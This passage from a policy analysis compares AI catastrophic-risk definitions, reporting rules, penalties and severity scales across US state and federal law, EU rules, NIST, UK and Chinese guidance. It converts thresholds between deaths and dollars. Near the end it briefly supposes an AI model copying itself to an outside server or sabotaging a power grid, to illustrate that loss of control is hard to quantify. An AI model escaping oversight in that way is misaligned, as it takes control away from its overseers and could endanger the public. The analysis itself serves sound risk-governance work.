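The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50 and the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. An incident that seriously injured 70 people would meet the current definition but not the original one.

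New York's law differs from California's mainly in what companies must disclose and when. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further publication requirements. It could make companies present their thresholds in a common format, but the act does not require this.

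Illinois's law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, though many of the duties start in 2028. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, names a mandatory independent audit as one of the law's most distinctive features.

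Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer. The audit checks compliance, including whether the company followed its own framework. If a company set a very permissive threshold and followed it, the auditor could still find that it had substantially complied. Illinois also requires companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which makes ratings easier to collect but not easier to convert between scales.

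The three states share a severity cut-off, so a reader can directly compare "catastrophic risk" in a California filing with the same phrase in an Illinois filing. The capability thresholds still vary by company. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares the three state laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also covers bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

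### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its backers include Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill comes from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). As of September 17, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

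The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' figures of 50 people and $1 billion, their single-incident requirement, and the phrases "materially contribute" and "foreseeable and material". It differs mainly in the conduct it covers, the incidents companies must report and the outside checks.

| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
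| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Bill |
| Weapons help that counts | Expert-level, for CBRN weapons | Same as California | Same as California | Not publicly available, for CBRN or cyber weapons |
| When loss of control is reportable | If it causes death or bodily injury | Same as California | Same as California | Always |
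| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Mandatory outside check | None | None | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit, plus assessments of adequacy for the largest developers |

Because the federal definition adds cyber weapons, it would probably cover the power-grid attack directed by criminals, though the bill does not define "cyber weapon". The definition also replaces "expert-level" with "not publicly available", so a model that gave fairly basic help could qualify if people could not get the same help publicly.

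The bill's "risk thresholds" are capability thresholds, which a developer uses to assess whether a model has a dangerous capability. A reader who searches company documents for "risk thresholds" may therefore find nothing or a different concept.

Unlike the state laws, the bill has a test for how much risk is acceptable. A developer's safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. The result therefore depends partly on benefits, which scales for the likelihood and severity of harm don't measure. Suppose two models each carry a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, or ten expected deaths a year. If one model speeds up medical research enough to save 500 lives a year and the other only generates video games, the first could pass and the second fail. Readers could therefore infer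 little about the size of a model's risk from a finding that it is "acceptable".

Independent verification organizations would apply the test. The Department of Commerce would license them to assess "very large" developers, defined as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods in its license application, so two verifiers could measure the same risk on different scales. The department would have to set minimum requirements for assessments and for company frameworks, including how companies identify their thresholds. It could use those requirements to create a common scale, but the bill does not require one.

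The bill would also stop states from enforcing laws that impose new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers for catastrophic risks. If it passed, it would probably override much of the three state laws.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk in the usual way, as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but gives no units or levels for either.

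For the most capable models, the important term is "systemic risk", which means a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model.

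The same six questions have very different answers for this definition. It covers several kinds of harm and sets no minimum number of deaths or monetary threshold. The harm need not come from a single incident. The closest term to a likelihood is "reasonably foreseeable", and there is no list of conduct. CSIS notes that the EU's approach includes disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm, whereas American laws use casualties and dollars. If hundreds of banks used products built on one model that led them to reject loan applicants because of their ethnicity, the EU could treat that as a systemic risk, but it would not meet any of the American definitions.

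A "serious incident" has a much lower severity cut-off. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough for a serious incident under the EU's rules, and "directly or indirectly" is a looser causal link than California's "materially contribute". A serious incident is something that has happened and that a company must report, so its counterpart in California is the critical safety incident. The EU's counterpart to catastrophic risk is systemic risk, which has no numerical threshold, so the EU's severity cut-off for catastrophe can't be described as one fiftieth of California's.

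### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, but does not specify how. The method is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must do so another way.

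A signatory works through six steps:

1. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.
2. Analyze each risk by gathering evidence, testing the model and modeling how harm could come about.
3. Estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be in numbers, in words or in a mixture of the two.
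4. Set risk tiers. The company must describe them in terms of model capabilities and make them measurable, and its model must not yet have reached at least one of them. It may add estimates of risk, or the model's tendencies to behave in certain ways.
5. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The company must explain how its tiers justify the decision. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment and the safeguards.
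6. Proceed only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, the company must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risk again.

The Code's examples for step 3 vary widely in format. One company may give a risk the single label "moderate". Another may describe the probability as unlikely and the impact as high, and a third may give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. The Code allows all three, but only the third provides quantities that a reader can multiply.

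The tiers in step 4 must be measurable, but the company measures a capability, so a test score can satisfy this requirement without being linked to a number of deaths or a probability of attack. The tier need not include the estimate from step 3.

Suppose company A sets its top tier for biological weapons at helping a novice make a known pathogen, and company B sets its top tier at helping an expert design a new one. A model that can do the first but not the second has reached A's top tier but not B's, though both companies may have followed every step of the Code's procedure. The EU has prescribed a procedure rather than a common scale, so the meaning of "Tier 2" under the Code depends on which company defined it. OpenAI, for example, defined its own three tiers.

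Companies must use tiers for the four compulsory risks, but may use other criteria for other risks. This makes gaps easier to find, such as OpenAI's lack of tiers for manipulation. Probability estimates are harder to find because signatories give their full frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore have estimates that are not public.

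### What each law penalizes

Under the state laws, releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk is not in itself a violation. California can fine a large developer for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaking its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case. New York and Illinois penalize the same things, but their maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois can also fine a company that skips its audit.

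The penalty for breaking one's own framework can fall on the more careful company. Suppose companies A and B release equally dangerous models. A's framework promises two months of outside testing, but A stops after one. B's framework promises no testing period. California could fine A, but not B, for breaking its framework. A could avoid this penalty next time by removing the promise, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The ban on misleading statements applies to both companies, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

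Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audit should help detect violations from 2028, although the auditor will check compliance with thresholds that the company chose.

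The U.S. House of Representatives bill would count each day of a violation separately, so breaking a framework for 30 days could cost up to $30 million. The bill comes closer than the state laws to enforcing a shared standard, but only indirectly. If a verifier found a very large developer's safeguards inadequate, the developer would have to respond to the findings but would not automatically be fined. If the verifier saw an "imminent catastrophic risk", the case would go to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", again without giving a probability.

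In the EU, companies can be fined for breaching the AI Act but not the voluntary Code. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Every developer of such models has the same duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so following its own framework is not a complete defense. The Commission could decide that a company had kept to its tiers but that the tiers were too permissive. It would have to judge this case by case, because neither the act nor the Code sets a level of probability or severity to check the tiers against.

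## Finding the scale in guidance from NIST and national AI institutes

Neither the American laws nor the EU's Code of Practice sets levels of likelihood, so the next place to look is guidance from government technical bodies. In 2012, NIST published a five-level scale with numbers for information security. Its AI guidance explains how to assess likelihood and severity but leaves each organization to set the levels. The British and Chinese governments also publish explicit levels, though not for rating individual frontier models.

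### NIST's guidance on AI

NIST published its broadest AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. In it, NIST asks organizations to record the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify, but sets no levels for either. It also does not prescribe a risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk an organization is willing to accept.

The Generative AI Profile, from July 2024, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks, including easier access to information about CBRN weapons, and suggests actions for managing them. It recommends factors for defining risk tiers but does not define any tiers. A company that says it follows the NIST framework therefore tells readers something about its procedure, but not what it rates as "high".

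NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or AI 800-1, is closer in subject to the companies' safety policies. This voluntary guidance covers deliberate misuse of powerful general-purpose models, for example to build a weapon or attack a computer network, but not accidents. The latest version is the second draft, from January 2025. Public comment on it ran until March 15, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*.

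A developer that follows it works through four stages:

1. Before training a model, write a "threat profile" for each kind of misuse: who would do it, the chain of tasks involved, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm.
2. Estimate the likelihood and impact of each profile, using both numbers and words if possible. The baseline is the set of tools that attackers already have, including other models, so the estimate is of marginal risk.
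3. Choose safeguards in light of the organization's own risk tolerance.
4. Compare earlier predictions with the real effects of similar models, where that information exists.

A completed assessment would name an actor and a baseline and estimate a likelihood for each threat, which is more than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind includes in its framework. But NIST doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, so two companies can follow its guidance and still make opposite decisions. Suppose companies A and B each estimate a 1% chance per year that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people. A releases its model because it tolerates up to 2%, while B holds its model back because it tolerates only up to 0.5%.

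The fourth stage could expose bad estimates, but only for fairly common harms. If a developer correctly puts the chance of a mass-casualty attack at 1% a year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. A decade without an attack would therefore hardly help anyone tell whether that estimate or one a hundred times lower was right. Predictions about frequent kinds of misuse, such as making sexual images of real people without their consent, are much easier to check.

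### The five levels in SP 800-30

NIST suggests using AI 800-1 together with its older guidance, including the September 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30). That guide does contain levels, and the table combines its scales for the likelihood of an attack, the frequency of an accident, and impact.

| Level | Range | Single score | An attack is... | An error, accident or act of nature happens... | Impact |
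| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very high | 96–100 | 10 | Almost certain | More than 100 times a year | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects |
| High | 80–95 | 8 | Highly likely | 10 to 100 times a year | A severe or catastrophic effect, such as loss of life or major financial loss |
| Moderate | 21–79 | 5 | Somewhat likely | 1 to 10 times a year | A serious effect, such as significant but not life-threatening harm to people |
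| Low | 5–20 | 2 | Unlikely | Less than once a year, but more than once in 10 years | A limited effect, such as minor harm to people |
| Very low | 0–4 | 0 | Highly unlikely | Less than once in 10 years | A negligible effect |

The ranges are scores, although they look like percentages. NIST explains in a footnote that assessors assign a likelihood score based on evidence, experience and judgment, and that this is not likelihood in the strict sense. It calls such numbers "semi-quantitative", meaning that their values and meanings do not carry over to other contexts. A likelihood of 10 on the 100-point scale means "low" and does not correspond to a 10% chance.

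Only the accident scale has a unit, occurrences per year. The attack scale has no time period, so "highly likely" could refer to next month or the next decade. NIST offers all the scales as examples for organizations to adapt, so two companies that cite SP 800-30 may define "moderate" differently. A reader needs each company's adapted version.

The levels suit an office network better than a frontier model. Loss of life can be enough for a high impact rating, with no minimum number of deaths, and the top level, very high, covers "multiple" catastrophic effects. An attack that killed 3,000 people and one that killed 3 million would both be rated very high. On the likelihood scale, an accident with a 1-in-20 chance per year and one with a 1-in-a-million chance are both very low. Most of the disasters in company frameworks would therefore get the same two ratings, very low likelihood and very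 high impact.

NIST's method for combining the levels can also give impossible results. An assessor rates how likely an event is, then how likely it is to cause harm if it happens, and looks up the overall likelihood in a table. *Fixing NIST 800-30*, by the FAIR Institute, which promotes a competing numerical method, points out that the overall likelihood can be higher than the likelihood of the event itself, even though an event can't cause harm more often than it happens. This occurs in seven of the table's 25 cells.

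The error can change the final rating. Suppose an AI system that controls part of a power grid has a 5% chance per year of a failure that would certainly kill 1,000 people. NIST's scales rate the likelihood of the failure as very low, because it is expected less than once a decade, and the likelihood of harm if it happens as very high. NIST's table combines these into an overall likelihood of "low", one level above the likelihood of the failure. A second table combines low likelihood with very high impact to give a moderate risk. If the likelihood had stayed at very low, the risk would have been low, although the expected harm is 50 deaths a year in either case.

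### What the national AI institutes report

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST and formerly the US AI Safety Institute, test frontier models. They report mainly on capabilities, such as whether a model can carry out a simulated attack on a computer network, and do not sort models into levels of risk. The minister pointed to the UK institute when answering a parliamentary question about whether the British government's risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

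The UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* bases the likelihood of a malicious act on whether someone intends it, whether they are capable of it, and how vulnerable the target is. Testing a model mainly informs the judgment about capability, so a test result provides only part of the information needed to estimate likelihood.

Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of simulated attacks on a weakly defended network. Criminals use it against ten real networks a year. On average, one in 20 of these is as weak as the simulated one, and the rest are secure. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.4 a year. If the criminals attack 1,000 networks a year instead, the expected number is 40. The test result is the same in both cases, so it cannot support a risk rating by itself.

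When an institute gives models from several companies the same capability test under the same conditions, readers can compare the scores directly, which is an advantage over company ratings. Translating a score into "High" or "Critical" still requires checking that the test measures what the company's definition describes.

Other recent government guidance covers AI products and uses. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is for teams that design, buy or run products containing AI. In July 2026, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published *人工智慧風險分類框架* ("AI Risk Classification Framework"), a procedure that Taiwanese regulators must follow when they write risk management rules for their sectors. Ratings under such schemes would describe the risk of a particular use, such as an AI system for screening patients, rather than how dangerous the underlying model is.

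### The thresholds that companies leave implicit

If neither NIST nor the institutes set a limit, a company must be applying its own when it decides to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that frameworks typically give no explicit number for this limit. A reader therefore has to infer it from what the company does.

An earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, after the number more than doubled in 2025. It also describes such a decision, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help people create biological weapons.

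This suggests that the companies act on less than conclusive evidence of danger, but it doesn't show how much less. If there is a 3% chance that a model has the dangerous capability, a company that considers a capability ruled out at 95% confidence would release the model without extra safeguards, while one that requires 99% would add them. Both could truthfully say that they add safeguards whenever they cannot rule the capability out.

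### The UK National Risk Register

The British government uses a numerical scale for national emergencies. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment, and the latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on July 14. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario separately for likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5.

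The likelihood bands and impact labels below come from the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The figures for deaths and costs come from the previous edition, the *National Risk Register* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | More than 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds |
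| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions of pounds |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions of pounds |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |

Likelihood is the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The period is two years for malicious acts, because such threats change quickly, and five years for everything else. The same score therefore means a higher annual chance for malicious acts than for other risks. If the chance is constant over time, a likelihood score of 4 means roughly 2.5% to 13% a year for a terrorist attack but 1% to 6% a year for a flood.

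The words are even less reliable than the scores. The British intelligence community's standard vocabulary, which the register uses, calls a 5–25% chance "highly unlikely". That phrase is the lowest of the five levels on NIST's attack scale but the second highest on the British scale. The 2026 guide also calls the 5–25% likelihood of a pandemic "High". That label makes sense because the register contains only rare events, but a reader who saw only the word would probably imagine a much higher probability.

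Impact labels also differ between jurisdictions. An attack that killed 51 people would exceed California's threshold for a catastrophic risk but would rate as "moderate" in Britain if deaths were its only serious effect. British officials assess seven kinds of impact, including damage to essential services, the environment and international relations, so a risk can rate as "catastrophic" without causing more than 1,000 deaths. In 2026, they raised the impact rating for a failure of water infrastructure to "catastrophic" because they found that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought.

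The government does not use these scores for frontier models. It treats AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses such risks separately because it considers the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective for them. In another parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the security minister said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also has an AI risk register, which includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

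AI enters the main register indirectly, because officials must consider how it affects emergencies such as cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a cyberattack on water infrastructure has a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact. If a new model doubled the chance of that attack from 10% to 20%, the likelihood score would remain 4. Bands this wide may be acceptable for emergency planning but would be a serious flaw in a rule about releasing models.

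### China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 15, 2025. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, summarizes the framework in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The summary lists five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on how intelligent the AI system is, how widely people use it, and in what setting.

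Each of these factors can affect both likelihood and severity, but none of them is a measure of either. A more intelligent system may be able to do more damage, and wider use creates more opportunities for something to go wrong. A reader can't work out the individual factors from the grade. For example, "Major" might describe a simple system that thousands of hospitals rely on, or a very capable one with a few hundred users.

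The framework addresses some of the risks that frontier companies worry about. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) interpret it as showing growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. But the grade depends partly on the setting and scale of use, so the same frontier model could be low risk in an app that translates menus and major risk in a system that runs a chemical plant. The grades are therefore a poor match for OpenAI's High or Google DeepMind's critical levels, which a model reaches before anyone has decided how to use it.

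TC260 is also working on a national standard for classifying and grading uses of AI, which could define the levels more precisely. The framework itself is guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as a governance "toolbox" rather than a new hard law, and version 2.0 keeps its overall structure.

### The government scales side by side

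| Publisher and document | Number of levels | Numerical? | Per what unit? | Binding on frontier developers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework and Generative AI Profile | None | No | None | No |
| NIST, AI 800-1, second draft | None | The developer chooses, with numbers if possible | Per threat profile; no time period | No |
| NIST, SP 800-30 | 5 each for likelihood, impact and risk | Scores, plus frequencies for accidents | Per year for accidents; none for attacks | No |
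| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, model tests | None for risk | Test results | Usually per task or attempt | No |
| UK government, National Risk Register | 5 each for likelihood and impact | Yes | Per two years for malicious acts, per five years for other risks; impact per scenario | No |
| TC260, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | 5 for risk | No | None; depends on setting, intelligence and scale of use | No |

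## Converting severity levels from one document to another

California's SB 53, OpenAI's two frameworks and the British risk register all give numbers for severity, but not always in the same units. Converting one into another takes four steps:

1. Fix the unit of harm. Check whether the number of people includes injuries, and whether "damage" means property or wider economic losses.
2. Fix the count. Check whether the number applies to a single incident or to a total over some period.
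3. Convert between deaths and money, using a stated price per death.
4. Place the cut-offs on one line and see where an event falls.

A reader can skip the third step when both cut-offs are in deaths or both are in money.

### Units and totals

SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does the same for a "grave injury". By contrast, *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US truck and bus regulator FMCSA, values the lost quality of life from an injury as a fraction of a death, depending on how severe the injury is. If a serious injury counted as a tenth of a death, an attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would be equivalent to six deaths, yet it would exceed SB 53's cut-off of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

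Dollar thresholds need the same care, because California's SB 53 counts damage to or loss of property, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts economic damage, which is broader. Suppose a cyberattack closed a country's ports for months and cost $300 billion in lost trade, but destroyed almost no property. It would meet the Preparedness Framework's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars but might not meet SB 53's threshold of $1 billion.

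The difference between one incident and a yearly total can be even larger. Anterola and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2024 that record $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints of internet crime. The total is more than 16 times SB 53's $1 billion cut-off, but the average complaint involved about $19,000, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the cut-off. Anterola and colleagues therefore warn that their own yearly estimates of harm can exceed $1 billion even if no single incident does.

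Incident sizes can be converted to yearly totals, but not the reverse. If an attack kills 60 people, the total for that year is at least 60 deaths, but the size of any one incident can't be worked out from a yearly total.

### From deaths to money

A cut-off set at either a number of deaths or an amount of money implies a price per death, which is the money divided by the deaths. For SB 53, $1 billion divided by 50 deaths is $20 million per death.

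Two research papers use the same dollar threshold but different death thresholds. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes criteria for judging company policies, defines catastrophic risks as those that can cause 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts for the research group MIT FutureTech. The top level of its severity scale starts at a million deaths or $100 billion.

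| Cut-off | Deaths | Money | Implied price per death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT survey, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Grading rubric | 10,000 | $100 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands (read as 2,000) | Hundreds of billions (read as $200 billion) | About $100 million |

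The last figure is rough because OpenAI uses words. With 5,000 deaths and $200 billion, the price would be $40 million.

Governments put a more deliberate price on preventing a death, called the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. This is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), and the department adjusts it for prices and incomes.

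SB 53's implied price is about 1.4 times the department's figure, and the Preparedness Framework's is about seven times that figure. The gap with SB 53 will probably close, because the law's numbers are fixed while the department's figure has risen from $9.1 million in 2012. If the department's figure kept growing at the same rate, it would reach SB 53's $20 million in about 2035.

A high implied price means that a company's cut-off for money is high relative to its cut-off for deaths, not that the company values lives more. At the department's value, the 2,000 deaths that would meet OpenAI's older cut-off are equivalent to $28 billion, about a seventh of the economic damage that would meet it. In the MIT survey, the cut-off for deaths is higher than the cut-off for money. A million deaths are equivalent to $14.2 trillion, or 142 times the survey's cut-off for money.

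### Placing the cut-offs on one line

The next table puts all the cut-offs in order at $14.2 million per death.

| Cut-off | Source | Equivalent in money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 deaths | SB 53, Frontier Governance Framework | $0.7 billion |
| $1 billion | SB 53, Frontier Governance Framework | $1 billion |
| 2,000 deaths | Preparedness Framework | $28 billion |
| $100 billion | Grading rubric, MIT survey | $100 billion |
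| 10,000 deaths | Grading rubric | $142 billion |
| $200 billion | Preparedness Framework | $200 billion |
| 1 million deaths | MIT survey | $14.2 trillion |

The grading rubric has a higher cut-off than the Preparedness Framework for deaths but a lower one for financial losses. Neither is stricter overall, so a reader has to compare them separately for each kind of harm.

The dollar value assigned to a death can also change which of two events is worse. Suppose one attack kills 2,000 people and does little damage, while another does $50 billion of damage and kills nobody. At SB 53's implied $20 million per death, the first attack is equivalent to $40 billion of damage, so the second is worse. At the Preparedness Framework's implied $100 million, the first is equivalent to $200 billion, four times the second. The order changes at $25 million per death.

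The table below shows how each document would classify these two attacks and a third that kills 600 people, assuming that each attack is a single incident and that the damage is to property.

| Scale | 600 deaths | 2,000 deaths | $50 billion of damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 and Frontier Governance Framework | Above the cut-off | Above the cut-off | Above the cut-off |
| Preparedness Framework | Below the cut-off | Above the cut-off | Below the cut-off |
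| Grading rubric | Below the cut-off | Below the cut-off | Below the cut-off |
| MIT survey | Severe | Severe | Catastrophic as property damage only from $100 billion; falls in a gap |
| UK National Risk Register | Significant | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |

The attack that kills 600 people falls between OpenAI's two cut-offs. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also address many harms below the older cut-off, so the company may still try to prevent an event that falls between the two.

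Converted totals are useful for comparing the size of harms, but they can't replace a document's own test. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would convert to $1.7 billion at SB 53's implied price of $20 million per death. It would still fall below the law's cut-off, because neither the deaths nor the damage is large enough on its own.

### The five levels in the MIT survey

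Saeri and colleagues needed one severity scale for 24 AI risks as different as privacy violations and weapons, so they defined five levels for each of ten kinds of harm. Four of the ten appear below, condensed from the full table that MIT FutureTech published.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations | At most a contained breach of basic data |
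| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to the collapse of privacy in a society |
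| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule | Total surveillance state |

The implied price per death varies even within this scale. "Severe" starts at about 100 casualties or $100 million, which implies $1 million each, while "catastrophic" implies $100,000 each. "Severe" also covers both 600 deaths and 600,000 deaths.

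The gap between "severe" and "catastrophic" losses, from $10 billion to $100 billion, arose during testing. Catastrophic losses originally started at $10 billion, but Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion because some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the top of "severe" at $10 billion.

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their area of expertise, experts divided 100 points among the five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. They did this once for a world with no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once for a world with practical, cost-effective ones.

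Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical measures, five risks stayed above 10%: those two (both at 12%), environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. All 24 stayed above 5%.

Experts were told to use the highest severity level that any kind of harm reached, so financial loss alone could make a risk catastrophic. Their answers therefore do not mean that they see a 10% chance of a million deaths from each of 18 risks. They were also rating the total harm from a whole class of risk over five years, rather than the harm from one incident or one model. A million AI-assisted frauds a year, costing $25,000 each, would add up to $125 billion in five years and count as catastrophic even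 if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels might not be equivalent across kinds of harm and that experts may have concentrated on one kind.

Probability estimates under a stricter definition are much lower. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments, one of which set its cut-off at 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The definitions explain only part of the difference, because domain experts also tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it.

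The survey's rankings by average severity need similar caution. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the average comes from numbering the levels 1 to 5 and weighting each by its probability. This treats the steps between levels as equal. A risk certain to cause substantial harm would score 3, and so would one with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm. In physical terms, the first means at most 99 casualties and the second a 50% chance of more than a million deaths. In the survey results, dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers tie at 3.49, although their probabilities of catastrophe are 21.5% and 16.6%.

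Other researchers already use these judgments. *Unmitigated* (2026) compares them with the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge and finds no relationship. Any flaw in the severity scale carries over into such comparisons.

### Harms that resist conversion

Harm to rights and democracy has no agreed equivalent in deaths or dollars. The EU's AI Act covers such harm, while the American laws leave it out of their cut-offs. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression, and their scale places it level with 1 to 99 casualties. They doubt some of their own placements and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of more than one million. A hundredfold difference like this would outweigh any precision elsewhere in the conversion. They propose a separate expert study to agree on a scale. For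 now, a reader can record these harms in words beside the numbers.

Loss of control is hard to convert because it describes how harm happens but doesn't specify how much. A model that copied itself to an outside server might be deleted the same day, or it might sabotage a power grid. OpenAI's loss of control tiers describe capabilities, so they don't give an amount of harm to convert. The practical solution is to write down specific outcomes, such as "sabotage that kills 200 people", and convert those.

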